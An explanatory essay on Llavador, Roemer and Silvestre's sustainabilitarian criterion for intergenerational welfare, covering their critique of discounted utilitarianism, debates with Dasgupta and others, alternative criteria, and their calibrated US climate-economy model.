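# The sustainabilitarian welfare criterion of Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre

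## Why do Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre reject discounted utilitarianism?

The economists Humberto Llavador, John Roemer and Joaquim Silvestre propose that climate policy should sustain human welfare, or a chosen rate of growth in it, for every generation. Most economists who study climate change instead use discounted utilitarianism, which maximises a sum of welfare in which later generations count for less.

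Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre circulated two joint papers in 2008. One fitted a model of the economy and the climate to data, mostly from the United States. The other examined the risk of human extinction in a simpler model without a climate. Roemer's *The Ethics of Distribution in a Warming Planet* (2009) laid out the ethical case and credited most of the ideas to the collaboration. Its journal version, *The Ethics of Intertemporal Distribution in a Warming Planet*, appeared in 2011. The climate model was published in the *Journal of Public Economics* the same year, and the book, *Sustainability for a Warming Planet*, followed in 2015.

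### Discounted utilitarianism and the discount rate

The argument uses a simplified model in which each generation lasts 25 years and is represented by one average person, so inequality among people alive at the same time drops out. A welfare path is the list u1, u2, u3, ... of successive generations' welfare levels. The feasible set contains all the welfare paths that technology, resources and the climate allow, taking into account the improvements that investment in research and schooling would bring. A social welfare function, W, gives each path a score, and the best policy leads to the highest-scoring feasible path.

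A plain utilitarian scores a path by adding up its welfare levels. Discounted utilitarianism uses the sum

W = u1 + βu2 + β²u3 + ...

where β, the discount factor, is a number below one. Suppose that only two generations will ever live and that β is 0.9. Welfare of 7 followed by 10 scores 16, while 10 followed by 7 scores 16.3. The plain sum is 17 both times. Roemer's complaint starts here: a purely ethical rule ought to be symmetric, so that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves the score alone.

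Economists usually quote an annual discount rate on welfare, δ, which shrinks the weight by a factor of 1/(1 + δ) each year. Many of them obtain δ from the Ramsey equation, which goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the return on capital, which equals the real interest rate in a competitive economy, and g is the annual growth rate of consumption, not the growth rate of welfare that Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre later require. η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer, and many economists also read it as a measure of aversion to inequality. The equation describes a person who has saved the right amount. Saving one unit today yields 1 + r units next year, but the saver values each of those units less, partly from impatience and partly from being richer by then. At the best level of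 saving, the gain and the loss balance, so 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, which is very nearly the equation above when the rates are small.

The climate economists William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman took r and g from economic data, chose η, and calculated δ from the equation. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, chose δ on ethical grounds. A Cato Institute overview gives the growth rate and overall discount rate that went with Stern's δ, and together the three values imply an η of 1. The other figures are Roemer's.

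| | r | η | g | δ | Weight on the welfare of people a century from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2008) | 5.5% | 2 | 2% | 1.5% | about 0.22 |
| Weitzman (2007) | 6% | 2 | 2% | 2% | about 0.14 |
| Stern (2007) | 1.4% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.1% | about 0.90 |

Governments still disagree about discount rates. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advised the British Treasury to cut its standard rate on costs and benefits from 3.5% to 3% and to leave δ at 0.5%, which by itself gives people a century from now a weight of about 0.61 relative to people today. In 2025 the United States returned to its 2003 guidance, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. Academics agree more on the rate than on the reasons for it. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but disagree on why*, found that both philosophers and economists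 settled on a long-run rate of 2%.

### Ethics in the welfare function, facts in the feasible set

Roemer's criticism of these rates is based on the rule that the welfare function should contain only ethical judgements about how to trade one generation's welfare against another's. Facts about physics, biology, technology and learning should go into the feasible set.

Nordhaus illustrated the case for discounting with trees. If trees grow at 5% a year without cost, 105 trees next year are economically equivalent to 100 trees today. Roemer accepts this arithmetic and adds that at 4% a year, 100 trees become about 5,050 in a century. But he argues that such growth is a reason to include very rich futures in the feasible set, not to care less about the people who will live in them.

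The argument from opportunity cost is similar to the tree example but more pointed. The Cato Institute overview describes a case in which spending $10 trillion today would prevent $100 trillion of climate damage a century from now. Invested at 3% instead, the $10 trillion would grow to more than $190 trillion, enough to pay for the damage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change objected in 2014 that no safe asset lasts that long. Roemer's rule answers the argument differently. If society really could invest the money and pass on the proceeds, the path on which it does so is already in the feasible set, and an observer who weighs all generations equally can choose it. The opportunity cost matters a great deal to the choice of policy, but it doesn't change the weights given to each generation.

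### The present generation decides

Roemer sorts the possible defences of discounting into three groups. One group rests on the preferences of people alive now, and it comes in two versions.

In the first version, humanity is like a single consumer who lives forever. Such a person may be impatient and prefer welfare this year to the same welfare next year, and β records the impatience. Generations then stand in for periods of one life. The other version has an altruistic parent in each generation, whose overall welfare is her own standard of living plus β times the overall welfare of her child:

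U1 = u1 + βU2

The child feels the same way about the grandchild, so U2 = u2 + βU3. Substituting this into the parent's utility gives U1 = u1 + βu2 + β²U3, and repeating the substitution indefinitely gives the discounted sum.

The algebra is correct, and for Roemer it shows what is wrong with discounted utilitarianism. U1 is the first generation's welfare, so maximising it gives later generations only as much weight as the first generation gives them. If parents are only mildly altruistic, the distant future hardly counts. Roemer holds that fairness requires equal consideration for all generations, and that one generation's impatience or affection cannot determine how much the others count.

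He also claims that economists who infer δ from market interest rates have adopted the immortal consumer, whether or not they admit it, because the savers whose behaviour determines those rates are acting on their own impatience. He concedes that he cannot prove that no other justification would lead to the same procedure, and Nordhaus does argue differently, from opportunity cost, and treats η as a view about inequality between generations. It is harder to dispute the narrower point that a δ inferred from people's saving measures how they feel about their own futures.

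### Axioms about infinite paths

A more abstract defence starts from conditions that any ranking of infinite welfare paths should meet. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that any complete ranking that meets two of them, monotonicity and continuity, is impatient, meaning that a path always ranks higher if the first generation's welfare level is swapped with a higher one from a later generation. *Monotonicity* requires that a path rank strictly higher than another if it is better for some generation and worse for none. *Continuity* requires that if every path in a series is at least as good as a given path y, and the series approaches a limit, the limit is also at least as good as y. Tjalling Koopmans had shown in 1960 that a longer list of axioms leads to a discounted sum. One of them is stationarity, which requires that adding the same opening period to the start of two paths leave their ranking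 unchanged.

Roemer doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about the convergence of infinite sequences, so he judges Diamond's theorem by the views its axioms exclude. Undiscounted utilitarianism is excluded only because it cannot compare two paths whose sums are both infinite, and Roemer thinks it is acceptable for an ethical theory to leave some questions open. Maximin, which ranks paths by the welfare of the worst-off generation, violates monotonicity because it ranks (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) equally. Leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off generation, and so on, is not continuous. Someone who finds any of these three views attractive has a reason to doubt the axioms.

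Freeman and Groom describe a difficulty with continuity, identified by the philosopher John Broome, that strengthens Roemer's suspicion. In the infinite setting, continuity can imply that a path with almost nothing for everyone forever is better than a path with decent consumption today and exactly nothing afterwards. But the theorem is also a problem for Roemer's side, because anyone who wants to treat generations symmetrically must give up completeness, continuity or monotonicity, and indifference between (1, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) is hard to accept.

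Roemer also makes a simpler objection about climate policy, which is that the theorems are equally consistent with many discount rates and so give no basis for choosing between Stern's 0.1% and Weitzman's 2%.

### Future people may not exist

The defence that Roemer accepts needs no impatience at all. Let p be the chance that a generation, having come into existence, is the last. The chance that exactly T generations live is then (1 − p)^(T−1) × p. A utilitarian who does not know when humanity will end maximises expected total welfare:

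p × u1 + (1 − p)p × (u1 + u2) + (1 − p)²p × (u1 + u2 + u3) + ...

The welfare of generation t appears in every bracket from the t-th onward. Its total weight is therefore the chance that at least t generations live, which is (1 − p)^(t−1). Collecting the terms gives

u1 + (1 − p)u2 + (1 − p)²u3 + ...

and this is the discounted sum with β = 1 − p.

The observer began with equal concern for everyone. The weights are unequal because a later generation is less likely to exist than an earlier one. Roemer does not think that including p in the formula improperly mixes facts into ethics, because the underlying welfare function is still the unweighted sum, and p enters when the observer takes its expected value.

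On this reading, there is a correct discount rate, and it does not depend on anyone's tastes. Stern defended his 0.1% as an annual chance of extinction, which makes β about 0.975 per generation. If Nordhaus's 1.5% were an extinction risk, it would imply a more than three in four chance that humanity dies out within a century. Roemer admits that treating p as independent of policy is highly unreasonable, but he keeps the assumption for simplicity.

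Hammond (2020) later gave this kind of discounting a fuller defence. He imagined people choosing a rule without knowing which generation they will belong to, and found that maximising "extinction discounted" total utility is an equitable and consistent aim. The result requires bounded utilities and survival odds that fall fast enough to keep the expected number of people finite. It supports Roemer's verdict on discounting and shows that utilitarians can answer the charge of unfairness between generations if they keep δ as low as the risk of extinction.

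### The dispute with Partha Dasgupta

Roemer directed some of his sharpest criticism at Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who had written on justice between generations since the 1970s. Dasgupta had conceded in 2005 that a person's well-being over a lifetime and humanity's well-being over generations probably do not have the same mathematical form, but he recommended treating them alike because it "helps enormously" in practice. Roemer found this amazing. He also criticized a passage in Dasgupta's *Discounting climate change* (2008) that gives two reasons for discounting future consumption: society may be impatient, and future people will probably be richer. Roemer answered that society must include our great-grandchildren, who cannot be impatient to consume something now, and that whether future people will be richer depends on the policy under discussion.

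Dasgupta replied in the same journal in 2011. He accused Roemer of misinterpreting other writers and misunderstanding settled matters. He also argued that ethical pluralism leads to a very different framework from Roemer's. In his view, Roemer dismissed much of the work on discount rates because he took an utterly narrow view of the settings in which economists evaluate policy.

The charge that Roemer misread Dasgupta has substance. In the disputed passage Dasgupta was discussing the discount rate on *consumption*. An extra unit of consumption matters less to someone richer, which the Ramsey equation represents with the term ηg. Roemer took the passage as a reason for discounting *utility* and called it incoherent, although he too accepted diminishing returns to consumption. He also described Dasgupta as taking the discount factor from market data, but *Discounting climate change* denies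 that discount rates are observable market returns and derives them from economic forecasts and a conception of distributive justice. The two men were closer on δ than their tone suggests, since Dasgupta wrote in that paper that he found the philosophers' case against discounting for impatience hard to rebut.

Pluralists disagree with Roemer more deeply. They think what we owe to later generations depends on several values, none of which settles the matter alone. Equal treatment is one, and others might be the burden on people alive today or the special ties between parents and children. A pluralist can therefore try different numbers for δ and η, look at the policies that follow, and revise them. Roemer sees this as ethics by convenience, but only someone who already accepts that symmetry comes first would see it that way.

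British practice gives an idea of the settings Dasgupta had in mind. Officials apply one schedule of discount rates to local schemes and to nuclear decommissioning, within budgets fixed in advance. An official comparing two such projects can reasonably take a growth forecast as given, because the choice does not determine humanity's welfare path. Climate policy, however, can alter that path. Freeman and Groom in effect allow for this difference by recommending an explicit welfare analysis, instead of a standard rate, for the largest projects and for effects more than 125 years away.

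Roemer (2013) maintained in *Once More on Intergenerational Discounting in Climate-Change Analysis* that every individual, whenever born, has an equal right to well-being, and that only the possibility that future people will not exist can justify discounting their utility. Dasgupta replied again in *Response to "Roemer, Mark 1+epsilon"* (2013).

### The quarrel with utilitarianism itself

In his 2013 reply, Roemer also distinguished two easily confused objections. One is that a discount rate can be too high, which a utilitarian can correct by following Stern. The other is to the reliance on utilitarianism itself, which Roemer noted neither side of the Stern debate had questioned.

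Roemer objects that a utilitarian looks only at the total. A utilitarian prefers welfare of 2 for one generation and 10 for the next to welfare of 5 for each, because the total is 12 rather than 10. Economists soften this by choosing a larger η, so that extra consumption for the rich adds little to the sum. A high enough η brings the ranking close to maximin, but Roemer calls the device ad hoc.

Lowering δ does not protect the worst-off generation either. Freeman and Groom model a textbook economy that depends partly on an exhaustible resource, with δ at 3% and then at 1%. The lower rate shifts consumption towards later generations, but on both paths consumption eventually falls below the constant level the economy could have sustained forever, and heads towards zero. In an economy where investment pays well, the risk is instead to earlier generations. Koopmans found that, with no discounting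 and an endless future, utilitarianism can require people to keep postponing consumption for the sake of their descendants.

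## What does the criterion say, and why does it allow growth?

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre judge paths by a guaranteed minimum level of welfare rather than the sum of welfare levels. In one version the minimum stays constant, and in another it rises from each generation to the next. They call anyone who uses either version a sustainabilitarian.

### The two programs

The constant version is pure sustainability. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2010), in *A dynamic analysis of human welfare in a warming planet*, state it as a search through the feasible set:

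maximise Λ subject to ut ≥ Λ for every generation t

Λ is a welfare level that every generation reaches or exceeds. On a given path, the largest possible Λ is the welfare of the worst-off generation, so the program is maximin applied to generations. Welfare means a person's own quality of life and excludes parents' satisfaction in how well their children live. The program sustains human welfare rather than nature itself, so a society could run down its forests and still meet the criterion as long as human welfare was maintained. Economists call this weak sustainability.

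The sustainable growth criterion adds a required growth rate, g:

maximise Λ subject to ut ≥ (1 + g)^(t−1) Λ for every generation t

The first generation must now have at least Λ, the second at least (1 + g)Λ, the third at least (1 + g)²Λ, and so on. Setting g to zero gives pure sustainability again. Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 + g)^(t−1) shows that Λ cannot exceed ut/(1 + g)^(t−1) for any generation. The criterion therefore scores a path by the smallest of these values, which is how Roemer (2011), in *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet*, writes it:

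score = the smallest of u1, u2/(1 + g), u3/(1 + g)², ...

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre usually describe the criterion as maximising the first generation's welfare on condition that welfare then grows at rate g, and the best path normally does grow at that rate. Strictly, welfare only must not fall below a minimum that rises at rate g. At g = 10%, the path (9, 12, 10.89) scores 9 even though the third generation is worse off than the second.

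Suppose that three generations will live and that only three paths are feasible.

| | A = (10, 10, 10) | B = (9, 9.9, 10.89) | C = (6, 14, 20) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism, β = 0.8 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 30 | C |
| Pure sustainability | 10 | 9 | 6 | A |
| Sustainable growth, g = 10% | 8.26 | 9 | 6 | B |

Discounted utilitarianism ranks C highest because the later generations' gains, even after discounting, outweigh the first generation's loss. Pure sustainability ranks A highest. Under the growth criterion, A scores only 8.26, which is the third generation's 10 divided by 1.21, while B scores 9 because all three of its adjusted values are exactly 9.

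### An equal claim for every generation

In *Intergenerational Justice and Sustainability Under the Leximin Ethic*, Roemer (2007) derives maximin from equality of opportunity, the view that society should compensate people for bad circumstances but not for the results of choices it holds them responsible for. In a model with one average person per generation, people differ only in their date of birth, which nobody chooses. Everyone therefore has an equal claim to welfare, and the natural solution is the highest level that all generations can share.

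Roemer allows welfare to differ between generations because some might be able to have more without any having less. His example is the steam engine, which one generation invents for its own benefit and later generations inherit. Keeping later generations at the inventors' level of welfare would not help the inventors. Silvestre worked out in 2002 exactly when maximin leads to rising welfare in this way. More often, an early generation that is poorer than its descendants can catch up by investing less for them. Maximin requires it to do so, and the best path then keeps welfare constant across generations.

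Economists began to apply maximin to generations soon after the philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Kenneth Arrow (1973), Partha Dasgupta (1974) and Robert Solow (1974) studied what would follow if the principle applied to the worst-off generation instead. Roemer, who later criticised Dasgupta sharply, prefers this rule.

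Rawls rejected this use of his principle because, as Long (2007) points out in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, he thought it would seem to rule out saving. A poor generation that builds up capital makes its richer descendants richer still, at its own expense. Rawls wanted poor societies to save until they could support just institutions, so he proposed a separate principle of just savings. The sustainabilitarian needs an answer to the same worry, since a rule that keeps a poor society poor forever is unattractive.

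### Giving up a claim

Llavador and colleagues admit that it is not obvious why the worst-off generation should make sacrifices for people who will be better off anyway. They start with what that generation might want. Parents often want their children to live better than they did. People without children may take pride in longer lives or space travel and want such progress to continue, even at some cost to themselves. They add that inequality over time feels different from inequality between countries. Someone in a poor country may refuse to make sacrifices for richer foreigners but accept them for unborn strangers who will be richer than she is.

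Roemer turns these wishes into an argument about rights. His benchmark, pure sustainability, gives everyone a right to the highest welfare level that all generations could have. In his 2013 reply to Dasgupta, Roemer says that a generation may choose not to enforce its own right but may not override the rights of others. Asheim (2016) uses this passage in *Sustainable growth* to clarify Roemer's position. The distinction explains how Roemer can let preferences justify growth after refusing to let them justify discounting, since a generation that chooses growth gives up some of its own welfare, whereas discounting the future for its own benefit would make other people worse off.

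The argument is weaker if later generations also lose. On path B, the second generation has 9.9, less than the 10 it would have had under pure sustainability, and the first generation has no authority to waive the second's right. In Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre's climate model, only the first generation falls below the benchmark, but the criterion itself does not guarantee this.

Asheim's simplest test economy shows how the argument might be repaired. Output is A times the capital stock, and each generation divides it between its own welfare and the capital it leaves behind. For welfare to grow at rate g, capital must grow at rate g too, so the first generation's welfare can be (A − 1 − g) times the initial capital. If A is 1.5 and the initial capital is 100, every generation can have a welfare of 50. If welfare must grow by 28% a generation, or about 1% a year, the path begins 22, 28,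 36, 46, 59, so the first four generations get less than 50.

But the second generation in this economy inherits 128 units of capital. If it stopped the growth, it and every later generation could have 64. It ends up with 28 only if it too decides to invest for its descendants. The waiver argument holds if each generation makes that decision for itself. The growth program treats g as fixed, but the argument does not justify letting the first generation fix it for all time.

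### Choosing the growth rate

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre acknowledge that they have no ethical theory that determines g. They compute the best path for several values of g and compare how much welfare the first generation would give up under each. Roemer (2011) models the choice by giving the first generation preferences over its own welfare and the growth rate, and letting it pick the feasible combination it likes best. He finds growth of 1% or 2% a year attractive because the first generation would give up little welfare for it in the climate model.

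The choice of g matters a great deal when growth requires a larger sacrifice. In the three-path example, A is best under the growth criterion if g is below about 5.4% a generation, B if g is between 5.4% and about 35%, and C if g is higher. Growth of 1% a year leads to B, while growth of 2% a year, or 64% a generation, leads to C, which is also best under discounted utilitarianism and leaves the first generation with 6. A high enough g therefore removes the protection for the worst-off generation that was the reason for abandoning discounted utilitarianism.

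Pluralists choose δ and η the way g is chosen here, by trying several values and judging the results, and Roemer dismissed that practice as convenience. He can partly defend choosing g this way, because the first generation is deciding how much of its own welfare to give up. But g also affects how later generations fare relative to one another. A higher rate favours the tenth generation over the second, and the first generation's willingness to sacrifice does not settle what those two owe each other.

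A positive g also breaks the symmetry that Roemer requires of a purely ethical rule. If the first and third generations on path B trade places, the path becomes (10.89, 9.9, 9) and its growth score drops from 9 to 7.44. The growth criterion makes birth date matter, as discounting does, but it favours paths on which the better-off generations come later rather than earlier. Roemer can answer this objection only by treating pure sustainability, which is symmetric, as the basic principle instead of the growth criterion. The value of g then reflects what people have agreed to give up.

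### When growth cannot last

The growth criterion has a technical weakness over an infinite future, because it cannot rank a path with high welfare above one with low welfare if welfare on both grows more slowly than g in the long run. Suppose g is 10% a generation and welfare can grow at only 9% in the long run. Then ut/(1.1)^(t−1) shrinks towards zero, however well everyone lives, so the path scores zero. A path on which every generation has a welfare level of 1 also scores zero.

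Asheim shows how easily this can happen. In his test economy with A = 1.5, growth of 50% a generation would require the first generation to invest everything and live on nothing. If the return on extra capital instead falls towards zero as capital accumulates, as in a standard growth model, no positive rate can continue forever, so the criterion selects no path. Asheim also objects that g stays the same however productive investment is, although it seems reasonable for people to save more when saving does more good.

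Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre respond by considering only values of g that the economy can sustain. Their model has a range of such values because educated people can keep producing more education and knowledge without diminishing returns overall. This restriction avoids the problem within the model, but it makes the criterion depend on a strong assumption about the very distant future.

Cairns and Martinet (2021), in *Growth and long-run sustainability*, describe growth that eventually ends. At any moment, the economy's stocks of capital and natural resources determine the highest welfare level it could sustain from then on. If people live below that level and invest the difference, the sustainable level rises and welfare can rise too. Once welfare reaches the sustainable level, growth must stop, and society should follow the maximin path from there.

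Cairns and Martinet illustrate this with an overfished sea. They measure the stock of fish, S, as a share of the largest stock the sea can support, and choose units in which the stock grows by S(1 − S) per period. A stock of 0.2 can support a constant catch of 0.16. If people catch less for a while, the stock recovers, and at 0.5 it can support a constant catch of 0.25, the highest possible. A path that climbs to 0.25 and stays there scores zero under the growth criterion for every positive g, although it looks like a good example of sustainable development. But Cairns and Martinet do not say how much the early generations ought to give up, and they present their growth patterns as illustrations without an ethical basis.

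### Poverty within a generation

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre acknowledge that representing each generation by one average person affects the case for growth. One of the best arguments for growth is that it usually makes the very poor better off, but a model without inequality has no poor people. Roemer takes this as a partial defence of pure sustainability, because the strongest reason to want growth is missing from the model. He suggests that a better model would include one rich and one poor person in each generation. The goal could then be to raise the poor to the welfare level of today's rich over some period and to sustain that level afterwards.

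Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet (2021), in *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity*, built a model with a rich and a poor country, each of which invests only in its own economy. They first applied a rule intended to protect the worst-off generation, which is to maximize the total consumption that the two countries can sustain. Because capital is scarcer in the poor country, an extra unit of investment there produces more. The best plan under this rule therefore holds the poor country's consumption as low as possible so that it can invest and catch up sooner, which places the heaviest burden on the worst-off people alive.

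They then added an aversion to inequality within each generation. With this change, the poor country gives up less, and its consumption rises over time while the rich country's falls, but the level of sustained welfare is lower for every generation. Using averages also creates a problem for the waiver argument. If the right to equal welfare belongs to individuals, those who are willing to sacrifice for the future cannot waive it for the poor, or for anyone else who objects.

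### Other ways to protect the worst-off

Several economists have tried to protect badly off generations without relying on maximin alone. In *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, Asheim and Mitra (2008) proposed sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which discounts the future only if the future is better off than the present. If the present is better off, its welfare gets no weight. For example, with β = 0.8 and weights scaled to add up to one, a path with 8 for the first generation and 10 for everyone after it scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6. If the first generation has 12 instead, the score is 10, the same as if it had 10.

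In *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, Dietz and Asheim applied the rule to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. When they allowed for risk, they found that future generations could be worse off than the present one if emissions continued as usual. In that case, the rule justified spending more on emissions cuts than ordinary discounting did, sometimes much more, and it justified stringent cuts even at a fairly high discount rate.

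Long's mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, which he and Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado developed further in 2009, takes a weighted average of the worst-off generation's welfare and the discounted sum of all generations' welfare. Long argues that a family line can be seen both as a single agent, which may discount its own future, and as many people, the poorest of whom have a special claim. He tested the rule on a renewable resource with β = 0.8. Ordinary discounting gives the first generation a harvest of 0.12, and later harvests rise towards 0.24. Maximin gives every generation 0.16. With a weight of 0.65 on the worst-off, the mixed rule gives the first two generations 0.15 each, and later harvests rise towards 0.24. Compared with maximin, the first two generations harvest slightly less, and distant generations harvest about 50% more.

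Rank-discounted utilitarianism does not depend on when generations live. In *Justifying social discounting*, Zuber and Asheim (2011) rank generations from worst-off to best-off and multiply the weight by a further factor of β at each step up. Path C therefore scores the same as (20, 14, 6), which satisfies Roemer's demand for symmetry. If later generations are richer, the rule gives the same result as ordinary discounting, but the reason is concern for the poorer generations, which happen to come first. If climate change makes later generations poorer, they get the larger weights and the discount rate becomes negative.

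These rules differ in how much they protect a poor early generation. Welfare never falls on paths A, B and C, so sustainable and rank-discounted utilitarianism agree with ordinary discounting and pick C when β is 0.8. These two rules mainly protect later generations. The mixed criterion picks A if the weight on the worst-off generation is above about 0.58, and C if it is lower. All three rules also need at least one number, β or the weight on the worst-off, that is as open to dispute as g.

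Asheim compared the growth criterion with six alternatives by adjusting them so that they all gave the same growth rate in one economy, then changing the technology. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism, rank-discounted utilitarianism and a rule that Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1978 still selected efficient paths on which later generations were no worse off than earlier ones, and growth slowed or stopped when investment became less productive. Calvo's rule applies maximin to a broader measure of welfare that includes each generation's concern for its descendants. Asheim suggests that this rule or sustainable discounted utilitarianism may fit Roemer's reasons for growth better than a fixed g does. Calvo's rule is appealing here because it derives the growth rate from the parental concern that Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre cite to defend growth. Asheim recognises that Roemer may not accept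 the comparison, because it relies on judging principles by whether their results match our intuitions.

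## What does the criterion recommend for a warming planet?

Llavador and colleagues applied both versions of the criterion to a model of the United States economy under a strict limit on the world's carbon emissions. Their February 2010 working version contains the full calibration and results. They found that Americans could permanently live better than they did in 2000, and that steady growth in welfare would require very little sacrifice from the first generation. These favorable results depend largely on how they measure welfare and how productive they assume education to be.

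### Measuring welfare

The welfare of a generation in the model is

u = c^0.32 × l^0.65 × n^0.02 × (781.55 − m)^0.01

Here c is yearly consumption per person, l is educated leisure, n is the stock of knowledge per person, and m is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes (GtC). A 1% increase in consumption raises welfare by about 0.32%, and a 1% increase in educated leisure raises it by about 0.65%. Welfare falls to zero if m reaches 781.55 GtC, which Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre associate with at least 6°C of warming and treat as catastrophic.

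Educated leisure is free time multiplied by level of education, because Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre think educated people get more out of an hour of free time. Knowledge counts directly because medical discoveries lengthen lives and because understanding the world is part of living well. The approach follows the spirit of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income.

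Some of the exponents have better support than others. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre set the exponent for leisure at twice the one for consumption without citing evidence for the ratio. They based the exponent for knowledge on American spending on research and software, which averaged about 5% of spending on consumption. For the biosphere, they used an estimate from the Stern Review that the damage to health from 5°C of warming would be as bad as a 5% loss of income.

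Nordhaus's model measures welfare by consumption alone, and he says that "consumption" can stand for many kinds of goods. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre consider this a mistake because some goods cause more emissions to produce than others. Teaching and research need mostly skilled people, while manufacturing also needs energy and machines. A single total for consumption would be valid only if every good affected the biosphere in the same way. It also leaves out one way of living well under a carbon limit, which is to consume fewer goods and have more education.

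### What passes between generations

Each generation in the model inherits capital, knowledge, education and atmospheric carbon from the one before. Capital and knowledge both lose about 79% of their value over 25 years unless people replace them. Producing goods takes skilled labour, capital, knowledge and permission to emit carbon, while producing new knowledge takes only skilled labour.

Education also uses skilled labour as its only input. The total skill available to a generation is 35.45 times the skilled labour that the previous generation spent on teaching. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre calculated this number from estimates that education took up 10% of working time, or about 3.3% of all time, and that skills grew by 0.67% a year.

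Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre impose a path for emissions rather than optimise it, because they think climate science cannot yet support a simple formula linking emissions to atmospheric carbon. They adapted a path from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report that would stabilise carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million (ppm). World emissions average 6.97 GtC a year in the first generation, 4.43 GtC in the second and 0.4 GtC from then on. The amount of carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level rises from 177 GtC in 2000 to 363 GtC. Nordhaus's optimal path, by contrast, has emissions of about 11 GtC a year in 2100 and a concentration that peaks at about 680 ppm in 2180.

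The first generation's 25 years ended in 2025, and the world did not keep to the path. Emissions from fossil fuels had reached about 10 GtC a year by the early 2020s. The second generation would have to average less than half that to match the model.

The United States receives either 24% of world emissions, its share in 2000, or a percentage equal to its share of world population, which is between 3% and 4% at first. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre treat the first case as an upper bound on American welfare because they doubt that the country could obtain more than its current share. They treat the second as a lower bound because a country with a small allowance could buy permits from others if that made it better off.

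### Finding a path

Steady growth is possible in the model only if skills, capital and knowledge start in the right proportions. All three can then grow at the same rate while emissions and atmospheric carbon stay constant. The American economy of 2000 did not have those proportions, so Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre looked for a path that reaches them in two generations.

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre began with a trial figure for the amount of teaching in the second generation. Given that figure, they maximised the first generation's welfare on condition that the second generation's welfare was higher by the required rate. They then adjusted the figure until the third generation also met its target. Steady growth guarantees that every later generation meets its target too.

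Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre do not claim that these paths are the best possible. They proved in a simpler model that the best path approaches steady growth over time, and they conjecture that the same holds here. If a better path exists, it would give the first generation more welfare at the same growth rate, so the results probably understate what the criterion could achieve under the model's assumptions.

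### The price of growth

The table gives welfare as a multiple of its level in 2000. The shares of time are those the economy settles into from the third generation onward, and they are the same whichever emissions share the country receives.

| | Year 2000 | No growth | 1% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation's welfare, 24% of emissions | 1 | 1.258 | 1.248 | 1.234 |
| First generation's welfare, population share | 1 | 1.169 | 1.159 | 1.146 |
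| Fourth generation's welfare, 24% of emissions | – | 1.258 | 2.631 | 5.449 |
| Time spent on education | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Time spent creating knowledge | 1.7% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Leisure | 66.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% | 63.6% |

Growth of 1% a year lowers the first generation's welfare by about 0.85%, and growth of 2% a year lowers it by about 1.9%. Only the first generation is worse off than without growth. With 1% growth and the larger emissions share, the second generation has 1.60 times the welfare of 2000, compared with 1.258 on the path without growth. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre therefore consider growth of 2% a year more attractive than none.

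Growth lowers the first generation's welfare only slightly because teaching is so productive. If a generation spends 1/35.45 of its time on teaching, or about 2.8%, the next generation is exactly as skilled as its teachers. Growth of 1% a year raises the necessary share to about 3.6%. The first generation therefore has to move less than one hundredth of its time into teaching, and its welfare falls by roughly the same proportion.

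The biggest change from 2000 is in research. The share of time spent creating knowledge more than doubles at every growth rate. It is above 4% in the first two generations, which have to build up the stock of knowledge from its low level in 2000. Education is more sensitive to the growth target, and on the path without growth it takes less time than in 2000.

### Better off with less

Consumption can change while welfare stays constant. On the path without growth, with the larger emissions share, yearly consumption per person rises from about $27,800 in 2000 to $41,100 in the first generation, then falls to $30,700 from the third generation onward. Better-educated leisure makes up for the fall in consumption.

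With the smaller emissions share, consumption eventually settles at $23,600, about 15% below its level in 2000, but welfare by this measure is 17% higher than in 2000. People have slightly less free time, but they are 35% more skilled, so the measure counts each hour of leisure as worth 35% more. If leisure counted in plain hours, welfare on this path would end up about 4% below its level in 2000. The claim that Americans could live better on a small carbon allowance therefore depends on something close to the assumption that education raises the value of every free hour in exact proportion. This is much less obvious than the general idea that education enriches life, which few people would deny.

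### Where climate damage enters

The biosphere's exponent is only 0.01, so climate change hardly affects welfare directly. When atmospheric carbon rises from 177 to 363 GtC, the gap below the catastrophic level shrinks from about 604 to 419 GtC. The ratio of the new gap to the old, raised to the power 0.01, is 0.996, so welfare falls by about 0.4%. The carbon level that Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre associate with 5°C of warming would lower welfare directly by about 1.7%. Carbon also reduces output in the model, but the rise to 363 GtC lowers it by only about half a per cent.

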